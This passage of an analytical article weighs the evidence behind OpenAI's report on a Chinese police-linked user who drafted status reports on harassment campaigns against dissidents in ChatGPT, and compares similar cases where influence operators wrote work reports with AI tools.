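OpenAI says it can't attribute the account to any specific operation. The obituary appeared in the month that Voice of America had identified, but OpenAI doesn't mention the user giving a date, so the timing is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. The combination of a fake obituary, gravestone photos and mass posting does match the user's description, but anyone could have read about those in the Voice of America story. Still, the match establishes that somebody ran this campaign and that the user did not invent it.

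### Hui Bo and his imitators

Hui Bo posts on X, where he had 11,055 followers in late November 2025. According to the user, operators tried to use X's automated systems against him by posting abusive replies to his tweets, provoking him into arguing back, and then filing thousands of reports claiming that his answers broke X's rules. The user claimed that X restricted Hui's account as a result. Operators also created dozens of accounts that looked like Hui's, so that people who searched for him would find the fakes.

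Some of the reported tactics were easy to see on X. On 29 November 2025, X made visitors click through a warning before they could view Hui's account. A search for his name brought up many accounts with the same name and profile picture, and none of the top results was the real one. The two tactics work well together, because a reader who finds the real account among the imitators still has to click through the warning.

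Some of the fake profiles listed an email address and a phone number that do not appear on Hui's own profile. OpenAI suggests that listing them could have been further harassment, which would make sense if the details were really his. If the details belonged to the operators, the operators could have used them to receive messages from people trying to reach him.

OpenAI could not confirm whether anyone sent the false reports, or how. This is a large gap because the user's whole explanation for the restriction on Hui's account depends on those reports. X can restrict an account for many reasons, and Hui may have broken a rule in an argument that nobody had staged. Lyngaas wrote that the investigators had matched the user's descriptions with "real-world online activity and impact". That is fair for the activity, but the only real candidate for an impact on dissidents is the restriction on Hui's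 account, and nothing OpenAI cites includes a public explanation from X.

The imitation accounts are better evidence, although OpenAI doesn't say when the ones on X were created. It does give creation dates for similar accounts on Bluesky, a smaller social network that works much like X. The user claimed that teams had created fake Bluesky accounts in the names of leading dissidents before the real people could join. A dissident who joined later would have to convince followers which account was genuine.

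Searching by hand, the investigators found five Bluesky accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui. A free online tool showed that all five were created on 5 December 2024. They also found smaller batches for Li Ying and for Cai Xia, a former professor at the CCP's Central Party School and a frequent target of Spamouflage.

One person or team probably created all five accounts, since five unrelated pranksters are unlikely to have chosen the same day. The date doesn't show who created them or whether the aim was to keep Hui off Bluesky. But this match is harder than most to explain by saying the user had read about the accounts, because the investigators found them through their own search and OpenAI cites no earlier report on them.

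### Three names and a sex scandal

The user also reported that the public security services had targeted three dissidents in one smear campaign. One of them was Wang Dan, a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, who had earlier been accused of sexual abuse. According to the user, operators created false claims that tied all three to the scandal. OpenAI does not name the other two or take a position on the original accusation.

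The investigators searched for the three names together and found posts that fit the description on blogs, Reddit, YouTube, Tumblr, Behance (a site where designers show their work) and elsewhere. The posts seem to have started around mid-2023. They were sensational, and often homophobic and pornographic.

The same three people appeared in the same kind of story on many unrelated sites, which suggests coordination. Many people could have had sincere reasons to write about an accusation against Wang, but they would have had no obvious reason to mention the same two other dissidents each time, and few would have posted on Behance, a site for creative portfolios. OpenAI's observation that this content "always used this trio of names together" is weaker evidence, because a search for all three names could hardly have found anything else.

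As with the obituaries, the posts fit the user's description well but carry no sign of who wrote them.

### The account that joined two campaigns

The user described attacks on Li Ying and on Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group. Li is better known as "Teacher Li is not your teacher", the name of an X account he now runs with a team. It is one of the platform's most influential Chinese-language accounts, according to Human Rights in China's *The Smear Campaign Against Guan Heng*. In December 2025 the account shared a story about Guan Heng, an asylum seeker in the United States who had secretly filmed detention camps for Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Guan's videos soon passed three million views.

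The investigators found an X account that had attacked both Li and Takaichi. This was more useful than insults against Li alone, which are easy to find and prove very little because many people may sincerely dislike someone so prominent.

On 19 November 2025, this account used the first version of the hashtag in five tweets, which claimed that Takaichi had ties to the far right and wanted war. It also posted one similar tweet without the hashtag. Investigators found that the account's only earlier activity was nine replies, posted between 13 and 17 January 2025, to a tweet in which Li had quoted a study by Safeguard Defenders.

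The replies insulted Li and the group and accused them of being foreign spies. One included a cartoon about an "alliance" of two agents, which showed two hands labeled "Defender" and "1450" (Taiwanese slang for paid online commentators) and a figure with the name of the group's research director, Dinah Gardner, on its back. Another combined a press photo of the group's founder, Peter Dahlin, with an image of the killing of George Floyd and a sarcastic caption about human rights in America.

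OpenAI adds that Chinese police had arrested Dahlin "a few days earlier". This seems to be a mistake, because the Guardian article it links to is from January 2016, nine years before the replies. The match does not depend on the arrest, but OpenAI's account can contain errors, and outsiders can catch them only when it links to a source.

The account had 15 visible posts, with a ten-month silence between the two bursts, which would be strange for an ordinary person. A sincere Chinese nationalist might well dislike both Li and Takaichi, but would have been unlikely to come across a hashtag that almost nobody had seen. So the same people probably took part in both campaigns, which supports the user's description of them as the work of the same organization.

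This is still only one account, and operators can sell an account or pass it to another team. Whoever ran this one may also have deleted other posts that would make it look different. OpenAI notes that earlier public reporting had tied Chinese police to campaigns against both Li and Safeguard Defenders, so the user's claim was plausible before anyone found the account.

### Claims that left nothing to find

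The user described in some detail a campaign against @xu96175836, a pro-Taiwan account on X. According to the user, operators used over 50 fake accounts to post hostile comments about it, sent its owner terrorist images in private messages, and filed false reports. OpenAI says it did not connect this claim to any visible activity.

Even a skilled investigator would not find private messages or false reports through a search. Only the sender, the recipient and X can see a private message. A false report is even harder to trace, because the target may learn that X has taken action without learning who complained.

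The hostile comments were public, so in principle the investigators could have looked for a group of accounts that appeared at about the same time, as they did with the accounts that attacked Takaichi. OpenAI doesn't say whether they tried. X may have removed the comments by then, or the comments may have looked just like the sincere insults that any pro-Taiwan account gets. In that case, the investigators would have had no rare phrase to search for, as they did with the hashtag and the "exhibition hall".

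Investigators mostly cannot check the offline claims either. If men posing as US immigration officials did warn a dissident, the only witnesses may have been the men and the dissident. The user did not name the dissident, so a reporter would not know whom to call. The police who questioned the young woman in China presumably hold the main records of her interrogation.

One of the claimed offline actions should have left a public trace, because it involved circulating photographs of hostile posters put up near the homes of a critic's relatives. OpenAI reports no match. The photographs may still be public, but they would be hard to find without the critic's name or the wording of the posters.

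Investigators could not see activity such as private messages, so the lack of a match is only weak evidence that these claims are false. These claims would also have been the safest ones to exaggerate in the status reports. A superior could look at a website or a fake obituary, but would have had more trouble checking whether a team had filed thousands of false reports or only a few dozen.

X could settle some of this, because its records should show how many reports it received about Hui's replies, which accounts sent them and why it restricted him. OpenAI acknowledges that some claims would require evidence that only the platforms have, but it does not mention asking X for any. The targets also have evidence. The owner of @xu96175836 must know whether the terrorist images arrived, and Hui could say whether strangers had picked fights with him before the restriction.

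### What the targets have said

Li's side responded to the case with a *Statement on OpenAI's Report Regarding China's Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It said that OpenAI had confirmed what Li and other dissidents abroad had experienced for years, and that the people responsible were "not an ordinary hacker group or spontaneous online mob".

Li's experience of the harassment is evidence that it happened. But the statement claims more than OpenAI did. It says the 300 operators in one province used thousands of fake accounts and more than 300 overseas platforms. In OpenAI's account, only the number of operators is for that province, and the other two figures are for the whole operation. The statement also mentions cyberattacks carried out with AI, but OpenAI describes none in this case.

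In OpenAI's June 2026 report, the other group of users who asked ChatGPT for insults against Li also wanted public information about him. The models refused to write personal attacks on him.

Besides being the subject of false obituaries, Jie was badly injured in an attack near the Queens Botanical Garden in New York on 15 July 2026. The Catholic University of America published a message he recorded in the hospital, in which he said that he had taken a severe blow to the head and had somehow made it onto a bus, where emergency responders found him. He remembered nothing from 16 July until the day he recorded the message.

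Jie suspects the Chinese government was behind the attack. He pointed out that his lawyers had added the government and its Los Angeles consulate to a lawsuit on 9 July, less than a week earlier. He also said he was giving federal prosecutors in New York evidence about a person he alleges is a Chinese agent. "They want to silence us," he said, and he asked people to assume a connection to the CCP if he died.

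Fu (2026), in *Recent incidents raise concerns of escalating CCP transnational repression*, counts the attack among four incidents in July that may signal an escalation against critics of the CCP. Fu wrote for ChinaAid, a Texas nonprofit that campaigns for religious freedom. The evidence is stronger for some of the incidents than for others. After an assault on the journalist Akio Yaita in Taiwan, police arrested a Hong Kong resident the same day, and the authorities' initial investigation pointed to a political motive. In California, burglars ransacked the home of Zhang Boli, a pastor and former Tiananmen student leader, who said he could not prove that the CCP was involved.

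Jie's case looks more like Zhang's. He has reasons to suspect Beijing, but in his message he doesn't describe the attackers or say how he knows who sent them. OpenAI's report doesn't show who sent them either, because it came out almost five months before the attack and describes no assault on a dissident abroad.

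## How much does the evidence prove?

The evidence makes it very likely that the user had inside knowledge of a real covert campaign, but it is much weaker on the size of the whole program. News stories tend to conflate these two claims with two others, that the user worked with Chinese law enforcement and that the acts described in the status reports took place.

| Claim | Best evidence | Main gap | Overall |
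| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user had inside knowledge | The user named a hashtag within days of the first known posts, when almost nobody had seen it | Only OpenAI can check when the user wrote what | Very likely |
| The user worked with Chinese law enforcement | OpenAI's attribution, and reports about arrests and police teams | OpenAI doesn't explain the attribution | Likely |
| The described acts took place | Public traces of the Takaichi campaign and of several attacks on dissidents | Private and offline acts left nothing to find | Very likely for some acts, unknown for others |
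| The program is national in scale | Meta's 2023 finding of operators in many parts of China | Nobody outside has checked the user's staff numbers | Likely, but of unknown size |

### What makes a match convincing

A match is stronger evidence when the trace is distinctive, like the awkward phrase "right-wing symbiont". Almost anyone could have written a post that simply called Takaichi far-right.

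The timing also makes it less likely that the user had merely come across the hashtag online. The earliest posts that OpenAI dates precisely are from 27 October 2025, and the user brought the status report to ChatGPT at the end of that month. That would have left about four days to find the hashtag and write it up. The user had also proposed most of the campaign's themes in mid-October, before any of the known posts, so they can't have been copied from those posts, although some were easy to guess.

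The user may also have read about an event. That is unlikely for the hashtag but quite possible for the death hoax against Jie Lijian, which Voice of America reported in October 2023. OpenAI doesn't say when the user wrote about the hoax. If the user wrote about it before the Voice of America story came out, this match would be much stronger evidence.

### The hashtag and the hoax in numbers

Bayes' rule is a formula for how far new evidence should shift a belief. In its odds form, it looks like this:

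odds after the match = odds before the match × likelihood ratio

Suppose the user was either an insider, who took part in the operation or learned about it from people who did, or an outsider, who made the reports up or pieced them together from public material. The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding the match if the user was an insider, divided by the chance if the user was an outsider. The numbers below are only illustrative.

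| | Hashtag | Death hoax |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Odds of an insider before the match | 1 to 4 (20%) | 1 to 4 (20%) |
| Chance of the match if the user was an insider | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of the match if the user was an outsider | 1% | 30% |
| Likelihood ratio | 60 | 2 |
| Odds of an insider after the match | 15 to 1 (94%) | 1 to 2 (33%) |

The table uses 60% rather than 100% because platforms remove posts and investigators miss things, so an insider's claims would not always lead to a match. The two columns differ only in how easily an outsider could have produced the match. A person inventing a plausible record would quite likely borrow from the news, but would need a lot of luck to come up with the hashtag.

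The result is sensitive to that last guess. If an outsider had a 10% chance of finding the hashtag, perhaps because they monitored Japanese social media for a living, the likelihood ratio would fall to 6 and the probability that the user was an insider would fall to 60%.

The ratios for all the matches can be multiplied only if the matches are independent. An outsider who worked from news stories would have gotten every widely reported event right, so three such matches with a ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of less than 8. The match on the five fake Bluesky accounts in Hui Bo's name adds more evidence, since the user probably hadn't read about them.

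The calculation also doesn't show who employed the user, because a police officer, a contractor and someone who ran a dozen fake accounts from home would all count as insiders.

### Were there really 300 operators?

If the user's province had 30 operators instead of 300, they could have opened a few accounts and posted some cartoons just as easily, so investigators would have been about as likely to find the hashtag. The likelihood ratio between the two team sizes is therefore close to 1, and the match barely changes the odds.

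The correct hashtag gives the staff numbers a little indirect support, because it suggests the user was an insider, who would be better placed than an outsider to know them. But an insider who exaggerated the numbers would also have gotten the hashtag right, since a superior could easily check it.

A superior might also know roughly how many people worked on the operation, which would make the figure of 300 hard to invent, though easier to inflate. OpenAI writes that the 300 operators "had been engaged in IO" (influence operations), which could include ordinary police officers who occasionally posted a comment.

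The 50,000 posts that the user credited to their unit don't show how many operators it had, because OpenAI doesn't say how long the unit took to make them. At ten posts a day each, 300 operators would need about 17 days, and 30 would need about five and a half months.

Some of the user's figures are also hard to reconcile. OpenAI presents tens of thousands of posts on foreign platforms as the total for the operation, yet the user's unit alone had supposedly made over 50,000 on Western ones. If both figures are right and cover the same period, one unit made more than half of all the foreign posts, which would be odd if other provinces had equivalent teams. The updates may come from different months, or the "total" may cover only the user's province, in which case it would not be evidence of national scale.

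OpenAI's own estimate, "at least hundreds of operators" across China, is cautious. The 300 in one province would be enough to make it true.

### The link to law enforcement

OpenAI doesn't say how it knows that the user was associated with Chinese law enforcement. Elsewhere in the same report, it gives reasons that readers can judge for themselves. In a case about emails to American officials and analysts, it attributes a set of accounts to China because the users wrote in Chinese, worked mostly during mainland business hours and connected through VPNs. They also claimed to work for a company in Hong Kong but used the simplified characters of the mainland.

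There may be good reasons for the silence. An explanation could teach other operators what to hide and help the Chinese authorities identify the user, who would then probably be in serious trouble.

Still, a lot depends on how OpenAI linked the user to Chinese law enforcement. A phone number or a connection from a police network would be evidence independent of the status reports. If OpenAI relied mainly on what the user wrote, the link adds no support to those reports, and a fake report would have misled OpenAI about both the user's job and the operation.

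The reports point to the police. The user described an interrogation and the work of plain-clothes officers, quoted a security official, and knew about teams in other provinces. A contractor who handled the paperwork could have written the same things, but OpenAI's wording also allows for that.

### What prosecutors and Meta had already found

American prosecutors charged 34 Chinese police officers in April 2023. The officers belonged to a Beijing task force called the "912 Special Project Working Group", according to the US Department of Justice's *34 Officers of People's Republic of China National Police Charged*. The group allegedly created thousands of fake personas and spread propaganda on topics chosen by the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the national police. Investigators had obtained a guide for new members that explained how to open accounts with temporary email addresses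 and how to avoid appearing to flood a platform.

Stars and Stripes (2023) gives an example from the court documents. In September 2021 "Marlon Pindos", supposedly a Facebook user from the Philippines, posted a video mocking a Chinese exile in New York. "Lacey Sutton" then called the exile disgusting, in Chinese.

The charges are allegations, and they are unlikely to go to trial because prosecutors believed all 34 officers were in China. They also concern a single unit in Beijing, although an FBI official described an effort across the whole ministry.

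Better evidence of national scale came in August 2023, when Meta attributed the Spamouflage network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. Nimmo, Torrey and colleagues (2023) reported in *Adversarial Threat Report* that the company had removed 7,704 Facebook accounts and 954 pages belonging to the network, which was active on more than 50 platforms. Separate clusters of people in many parts of China, sometimes hundreds of miles apart, ran the accounts. Each cluster kept something like office hours, posting in bursts in the mid-morning, early afternoon and evening, with breaks for lunch and supper.

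The clusters also seemed to take instructions from the same place. They shared proxy servers, which disguise where a connection comes from, and hundreds of accounts posted identical "personal" comments on many websites. Some comments included a serial number, apparently because an operator had copied them from a numbered list and forgotten to delete the number.

Meta could see much of this in its own data, without relying on anyone's description. The pattern fits the user's references to teams in several provinces, but it doesn't show how many teams there were or how large they were. It's also unclear whether Spamouflage and the "cyber special operations" are the same program. OpenAI connects them through the "exhibition hall" website and the use of Blogspot and Pixiv, which Meta had also seen in 2023.

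Meta's finding is not fully independent of OpenAI's, because Nimmo worked on both. Michigan Public's *Meta says Chinese, Russian influence operations are among the biggest* (2023) notes that Meta also didn't explain how it had linked the network to the Chinese government. The two companies had different data, but any mistake Nimmo made in reasoning about the Chinese police in 2023 could have carried over into OpenAI's finding. The American criminal investigation is more independent, though the prosecutors work for a government that has its own disputes with Beijing.

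These earlier findings are good reason to think that Chinese police run such operations, whatever the user wrote, so in Bayes' rule they belong in the prior odds, before the match is considered. They do little to show that the user was an insider, because an outsider could have read the charges and Meta's report and used them as a model. OpenAI notes that some of the behavior the user described aligns "with public reporting", which supports the existence of the operation much more than it supports the user's credibility.

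### Could the user have exaggerated?

Exaggeration is the most plausible of the rival explanations. Prosecutors allege that the Beijing task force tracked its officers' performance and rewarded those who ran several personas without being detected. If the user's unit had a similar system, everyone in it had a reason to overstate their results. Nimmo raised the same possibility to Michigan Public in 2023, asking whether such operators wanted to reach an audience or just to show their paymasters that they were posting a lot.

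On the other hand, the user admitted that fewer than 150 posts had received over 300 shares or comments, that platforms had removed almost 200 accounts, and that the attempt with the forged court documents was unfinished. Someone who only wanted to impress a superior would have left out these poor results.

But these may not have been admissions in the original Chinese, and it's hard to tell without the surrounding text. "Fewer than 150" is OpenAI's wording. The user may have written that more than 140 posts had passed 300 shares, and meant it as a success. The lost accounts could have been mentioned in a request for more staff or better equipment.

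The poor results are therefore good evidence that the user didn't invent the operation, but weaker evidence that the user reported every number honestly. The claims about the operation's effects are the most doubtful. For example, the user could have seen on X that Hui's account was restricted and taken credit for it. Exaggeration wouldn't be evidence against the user being an insider, since an insider would have a reason to impress superiors.

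### Could several people have shared the account?

Colleagues in an office could well share a login, especially to a service that isn't available in China, and CyberScoop refers to a "group". A shared login would help explain why the reports covered so many subjects.

If several insiders wrote the reports, the main findings would be little affected. Several insiders are at least as good a source as one, and if they wrote separately, agreement between their reports would be stronger evidence. The details would be harder to interpret, though, because "their province" in one report and "their unit" in another might belong to different people. That could explain why the figures for foreign posts are so inconsistent.

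### Could someone have made it all up?

A hoaxer, or someone who wanted to embarrass China, could have fed ChatGPT false police reports in the hope that OpenAI would find and publish them. OpenAI was already publishing threat reports by then, so the idea isn't absurd.

Forging the reports would have taken a lot of work. The forger would have had to write a plan in mid-October and then either post the cartoons and videos or find them within days. One X account that used the hashtag had attacked Li Ying ten months earlier, and the fake Bluesky accounts dated from a month before that. A forger who had done all this would have been running a real harassment campaign, even if the 300 colleagues were invented. It would also be strange to do so much work and leave the videos with only four views.

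There is no sign that OpenAI found the posts first and then wrote the user's claims to fit them, though a skeptic could suspect it. That would be a serious fraud that several employees would have to keep quiet about, and OpenAI would probably have left ChatGPT's editing of the status reports out of an invented story.

### Why OpenAI's word matters so much

The strongest part of the evidence requires trusting OpenAI, because only its records contain the dates of the plan and the status report.

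OpenAI could have shown more of its evidence. It quotes only a few short terms from the Chinese user's reports, such as the hashtag and the name of the website. In a case about a Cambodian dating scam in the same OpenAI report, it printed a translated, redacted excerpt from one of the scammers' status reports.

OpenAI's interest in promoting "democratic AI" also shows in its other reports. In February 2025, it described its investigative tools as a way to protect such AI against "adversarial authoritarian regimes", and said that it published its reports to support the efforts of the US and allied governments, among others. OpenAI also has a commercial interest, because it needs data centers for its business. In June 2026, in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, it accused Chinese accounts of spreading claims that data centers raise electricity prices. According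 to The Standard's *OpenAI says Chinese propaganda is being deployed to foment dissent*, OpenAI did not name the Chinese technology company to which it had traced these accounts.

These interests are more likely to affect which cases OpenAI publishes, and how it frames them, than whether a hashtag exists. They could also affect which matches it reports. An investigator who checks a hundred vague claims will match a few by luck. Luck is an unlikely explanation for a match on a phrase as odd as the hashtag, but a more plausible one for a match on a claim such as "operators insulted Li Ying".

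OpenAI says that the user's activity "paints a clear and consistent picture" of how Chinese law enforcement works, but then ends the case by writing, "We cannot prove or disprove all the user's claims." Baker's newsletter has a similar caveat. Consistency is weak evidence when all the reports come from one account, because one person could exaggerate in the same way throughout.

### China's response and outside assessments

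The Chinese government denied the accusation without giving details. On 26 February, the day after OpenAI published the case, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she was not familiar with it and did "not see any basis for this accusation", according to Savov's *OpenAI says ChatGPT refused to help Chinese influence operations*. A day later she called the allegations completely groundless, Jiji Press reported.

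Neither answer appears in the ministry's English transcripts for 26 February (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 26, 2026*) and 27 February. The ministry may have left the questions out. The denials are almost no evidence either way, because the ministry would presumably deny the operation whether or not it existed.

Independent experts have added little evidence so far. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who commented on the case for Lyngaas's story, saw it as a sign that competition over AI extends to the daily work of China's surveillance and information apparatus. He was interpreting OpenAI's findings, and the story doesn't mention him seeing the logs or repeating the searches.

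No outside researcher appears to have published a check of the matches. OpenAI could let an independent researcher confirm the date of the plan and the date the user first mentioned the hashtag, without publishing any conversation.

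## Have other influence operators written their work reports in ChatGPT?

Yes, OpenAI described work reports or performance reviews in at least six other cases between February 2025 and October 2026, and sales pitches or project proposals in several more. The table lists the main ones, most of them by the nicknames OpenAI gave them.

| Case | Paperwork in ChatGPT | What it revealed | Who wrote it, according to OpenAI |
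| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer Review (February 2025) | Sales pitches, code and a year-end performance review | A tool for monitoring social media | Users probably in China |
| Sneer Review (June 2025) | A performance review | How the team set up and ran its fake accounts | Users writing in Chinese, one of whom claimed to be a propaganda official |
| October 2025 accounts | Proposals and project plans | Plans to monitor social media and track Uyghurs' travel | Individuals apparently linked to Chinese government entities |
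| Data Center Bandwagon (June 2026) | Work reports, one of them about Facebook | How the team tried to avoid detection | Probably staff of a private company with provincial government clients |
| Tech and Tariffs (June 2026) | Work reports | OpenAI doesn't describe their contents | Users probably in China, institution unknown |
| Dark Clark (October 2026) | Reports to an unknown superior | A fake research center and several smear campaigns | Operators in Russia, possibly tied to a known network |

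### Pitches, plans and performance reviews

According to OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025), a group of users had ChatGPT write pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool that would search X, Facebook, Telegram and other platforms for conversations about Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights protests. They also had it proofread claims that their findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and Britain. Another account in the group used ChatGPT to debug code for the tool, which mostly relied on a small open-weight model from Meta. The same account also produced an apparent year-end performance review, in which the author claimed to have generated phishing emails for clients in China.

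OpenAI could not verify the claims and does not know whether anyone used the code. The code is still better evidence than the pitches, because it suggests that someone was building the tool. The claim about embassies comes from advertising, and sellers often boast about important customers.

In the Sneer Review case, the users mainly had ChatGPT write short social media comments, including dozens attacking a Taiwanese game about resistance to the CCP. They also had it write a performance review of the operation, with timelines, target platforms and routine tasks, starting with logging in to each account. OpenAI found that the accounts' behavior closely matched these tasks. Such a comparison is a good check on a work report because the investigators could identify the accounts independently, from the comments ChatGPT had written for them.

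The October 2025 accounts left much less to check, because their users were describing tools they hoped to build or sell. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes one user who wanted promotional materials and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client. A second user asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model", which would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by people the authorities had classed as high-risk. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government entity had used either tool, and if the tools were never built, there would be no posts to search for.

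Both groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report had ChatGPT edit work reports as well as write propaganda. The Data Center Bandwagon group, which blamed data centers for Americans' electricity bills, had studied Facebook closely. In one report, the operators planned to build trustworthy personas around daily life, combine ordinary posts with paid advertising, and keep backup accounts in case Facebook removed the first ones. They also planned to keep their accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice they were coordinated. Such a report is probably more useful to Facebook than a list of fake accounts, since the operators can replace the accounts in a day but would need longer to change how they work.

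One user in the Tech and Tariffs group, which attacked American policy on both subjects, called the accounts they ran a "water army" (水军), a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI mentions this group's work reports only in passing.

### Searching for text or for a description

In most of these cases, ChatGPT also wrote the posts. An investigator could search online for a sentence from the chat log and see which account had published it. A long sentence rarely appears twice by chance, so an exact match links a ChatGPT user to a particular social media account with little need for judgment.

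In a Philippine operation that OpenAI called High Five, the comments typically had at most ten words, so two people could easily write the same one. But dozens of TikTok accounts posted them under videos on the same five channels, which is much less likely to be a coincidence. The operators had also used ChatGPT to write pitches claiming they had created five channels promoting President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and the investigators found all five.

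In the February 2026 case, ChatGPT wrote none of the posts that investigators found, so they had to search from the user's descriptions and judge whether the results fit. The descriptions contained at most a short exact phrase, such as the hashtag against Takaichi, and some contained none.

An exact-text search can also fail. The Peer Review users had ChatGPT write comments about Chinese dissident groups and American politics, but OpenAI could not find the comments online. In another case, OpenAI concluded that the operator of a website linked to IUVM, a pro-Iranian network, had very probably rewritten ChatGPT's articles before publishing them. It had used its own models to compare the meaning of the two versions. Similar meaning is weaker evidence than an exact match, because two writers arguing for the same position may produce similar articles.

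Searching for exact text also finds only what ChatGPT wrote, so even a perfect search would have missed the forged court documents and the posters outside a family's home. Work reports can cover a whole operation, including the parts carried out offline or with other models, but they contain only what the operators chose to tell their superiors.

### Dark Clark

The closest parallel to the Chinese user's reports is a Russian operation. OpenAI named it Dark Clark after a fake persona, "Mia Clark". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content.

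In one scheme, the operators posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. The operators reported that some schools complied and sent photographs, and that Peruvian and Polish media then covered the events. OpenAI confirmed that the articles had appeared and that one had drawn a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. As in the Chinese case, investigators worked from the operators' own description and could confirm the parts that had happened in public.

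Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also used ChatGPT for some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. The Iranian operators in the same OpenAI report likewise used ChatGPT both to improve articles by seven fake journalists and to draft internal reports. Antoniuk writes that OpenAI identified nearly 100 articles under those names at roughly a dozen outlets.

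Lautman notes that some of the Dark Clark reports exaggerated the operation's successes or took credit for things that had happened without it. This makes it more plausible that the Chinese user also exaggerated. But OpenAI rated Dark Clark at Category Five on *The Breakout Scale*, higher than any operation it had disrupted before, so an operation can inflate its reports and still be real and unusually effective.

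Another group, probably Chinese, exaggerated much more. Its members used ChatGPT for what looked like marketing materials, which claimed that they found influential people with machine learning, ran fake social media campaigns and recruited intelligence sources. OpenAI found activity of this kind, but it involved only nine X accounts and one website. These operators were apparently looking for customers, so they had a stronger reason to exaggerate than someone writing to a superior who already knows the unit.

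### How firmly did OpenAI identify the authors?

High Five is the most firmly identified, because OpenAI connected it to a named marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc. For the Data Center Bandwagon group, OpenAI gives a type of employer but no name. OpenAI found signs that Dark Clark was connected to Politology, a Russian organization with roots in the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence network, but could not determine whether the same people were behind both.

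OpenAI has been cautious about what users wrote about their jobs. In the Sneer Review case, one user claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI said it had no independent evidence for this. The same group of accounts also produced an essay on how members of the public security organizations should cultivate self-discipline, which points to the police instead. The Tech and Tariffs users repeatedly used police terminology, for example when requesting risk assessments of protests and petitioners, but OpenAI said it could not establish exactly where they worked.

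By contrast, OpenAI linked the February 2026 user to Chinese law enforcement without any such caveat, which is a small hint that its investigators had more evidence than the user's own words.

### Why do operators take the risk?

OpenAI called it ironic that the June 2026 groups had used American AI to write about American AI, and said it could not determine why they had done so. Nobody outside the groups really knows, but the cases offer some clues.

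Language is a good explanation for why influence operators use ChatGPT to write foreign posts, but a Chinese police unit doesn't need a foreign chatbot to write to its superiors in Chinese. A Russian group that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 wrote its prompts in Russian, had ChatGPT produce mostly English comments, and told it to hide any linguistic clues that the writers were Russian. Without such help, Russian wording can slip through. OpenAI noticed that the website the group was promoting called Germany's former "traffic-light" government "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

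Operators may write their work reports in ChatGPT because it is convenient. In October 2025, OpenAI wrote that the accounts linked to Chinese government entities looked like individuals using ChatGPT, rather than institutions adopting it on a large scale. An employee with a monthly report due may use the best writing tool available, whatever the office rules are. If so, the employee saves an hour, but others bear most of the consequences when the operation is exposed. This is conjecture, and it does not fit every group. Lautman cites a July 2026 investigation that found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions at Politology, so that organization seems to have known about the use and paid for it.

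Some operators may also have thought of the operation as secret and the paperwork as harmless, even though the reports, unlike the posts, were not meant to be public. The Peer Review tool and the February 2026 user's unit both relied mainly on open-weight models, but documents about the work ended up in ChatGPT.

The operators also appear to have faced few consequences for being caught. OpenAI bans their accounts but rarely names individuals, and it believes the High Five operators tried several times to come back after the first ban.

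These cases don't show how common the habit is. Operators who keep their paperwork on their own machines never appear in OpenAI's reports, and they may well be the majority. Other AI companies may hold similar documents. The Politology invoices for Claude suggest Anthropic had at least one such customer, but they don't show what the customer typed. CyberScoop compared OpenAI's February 2026 findings with a Google report from the same month and saw the same general pattern of limited, targeted use, but the comparison wasn't specifically about work reports.

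### False warnings about ChatGPT

Starting in late 2025, a set of X accounts claimed that someone had compromised their ChatGPT data and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI calls the claims entirely false and thinks the accounts probably belonged to the same network as Tech and Tariffs.

The evidence for the connection is that these accounts repeatedly interacted with the Tech and Tariffs accounts and amplified them. They also reposted a message about American intelligence agencies allegedly hacking mobile networks, which a Tech and Tariffs user had written with ChatGPT. Once, accounts from both sets quoted the same post by an unrelated person within a few hours of each other. Every account that quoted it looked fake and dated from late 2025, and X appears to have suspended them all without OpenAI's involvement.

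This is fairly good evidence of coordination, but it doesn't show that the same people wrote both sets of posts, because one group can hire another to amplify it. OpenAI was both the target and the investigator, so it had a reason to see an organized campaign. If OpenAI is right, people were spreading a scare about ChatGPT's security while others in their network trusted it with their work reports.

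The warnings reached hardly anyone, and OpenAI put the whole operation in Category One. The warnings began before the February 2026 report came out, so they can't have been a response to it.

### Have operators changed their habits?

Publicity about earlier cases doesn't seem to have stopped operators from using ChatGPT for their work reports. OpenAI had already published the Peer Review, Sneer Review and October 2025 cases when the Chinese user asked ChatGPT to polish the report on the Takaichi campaign. The user may not have known about those cases, since a provincial police office has little reason to read an American company's threat reports.

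The February 2026 case got much more attention, but at least one group kept writing work reports in ChatGPT after it. According to Bot Mutiny, the Dark Clark operators reported on a fake email address that they claimed to have used in May 2026, so they must have written that report at least two months after the Chinese case became public. The evidence about Chinese operators is less clear. OpenAI published the Data Center Bandwagon and Tech and Tariffs cases on 10 June 2026, but it doesn't say when those users wrote their work reports, which could have been before February.

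Operators have changed other habits. A Russian operation called Stop News had relied heavily on AI-generated images. When it reappeared after Meta and OpenAI exposed it, OpenAI found that it was producing far fewer images and concentrating on text, including scripts for short news-style videos. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign interference online, also reported that the operation's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" since the two companies' reports. The timing suggests that the operators were reacting to the publicity, though they may simply have found that the images didn't work.

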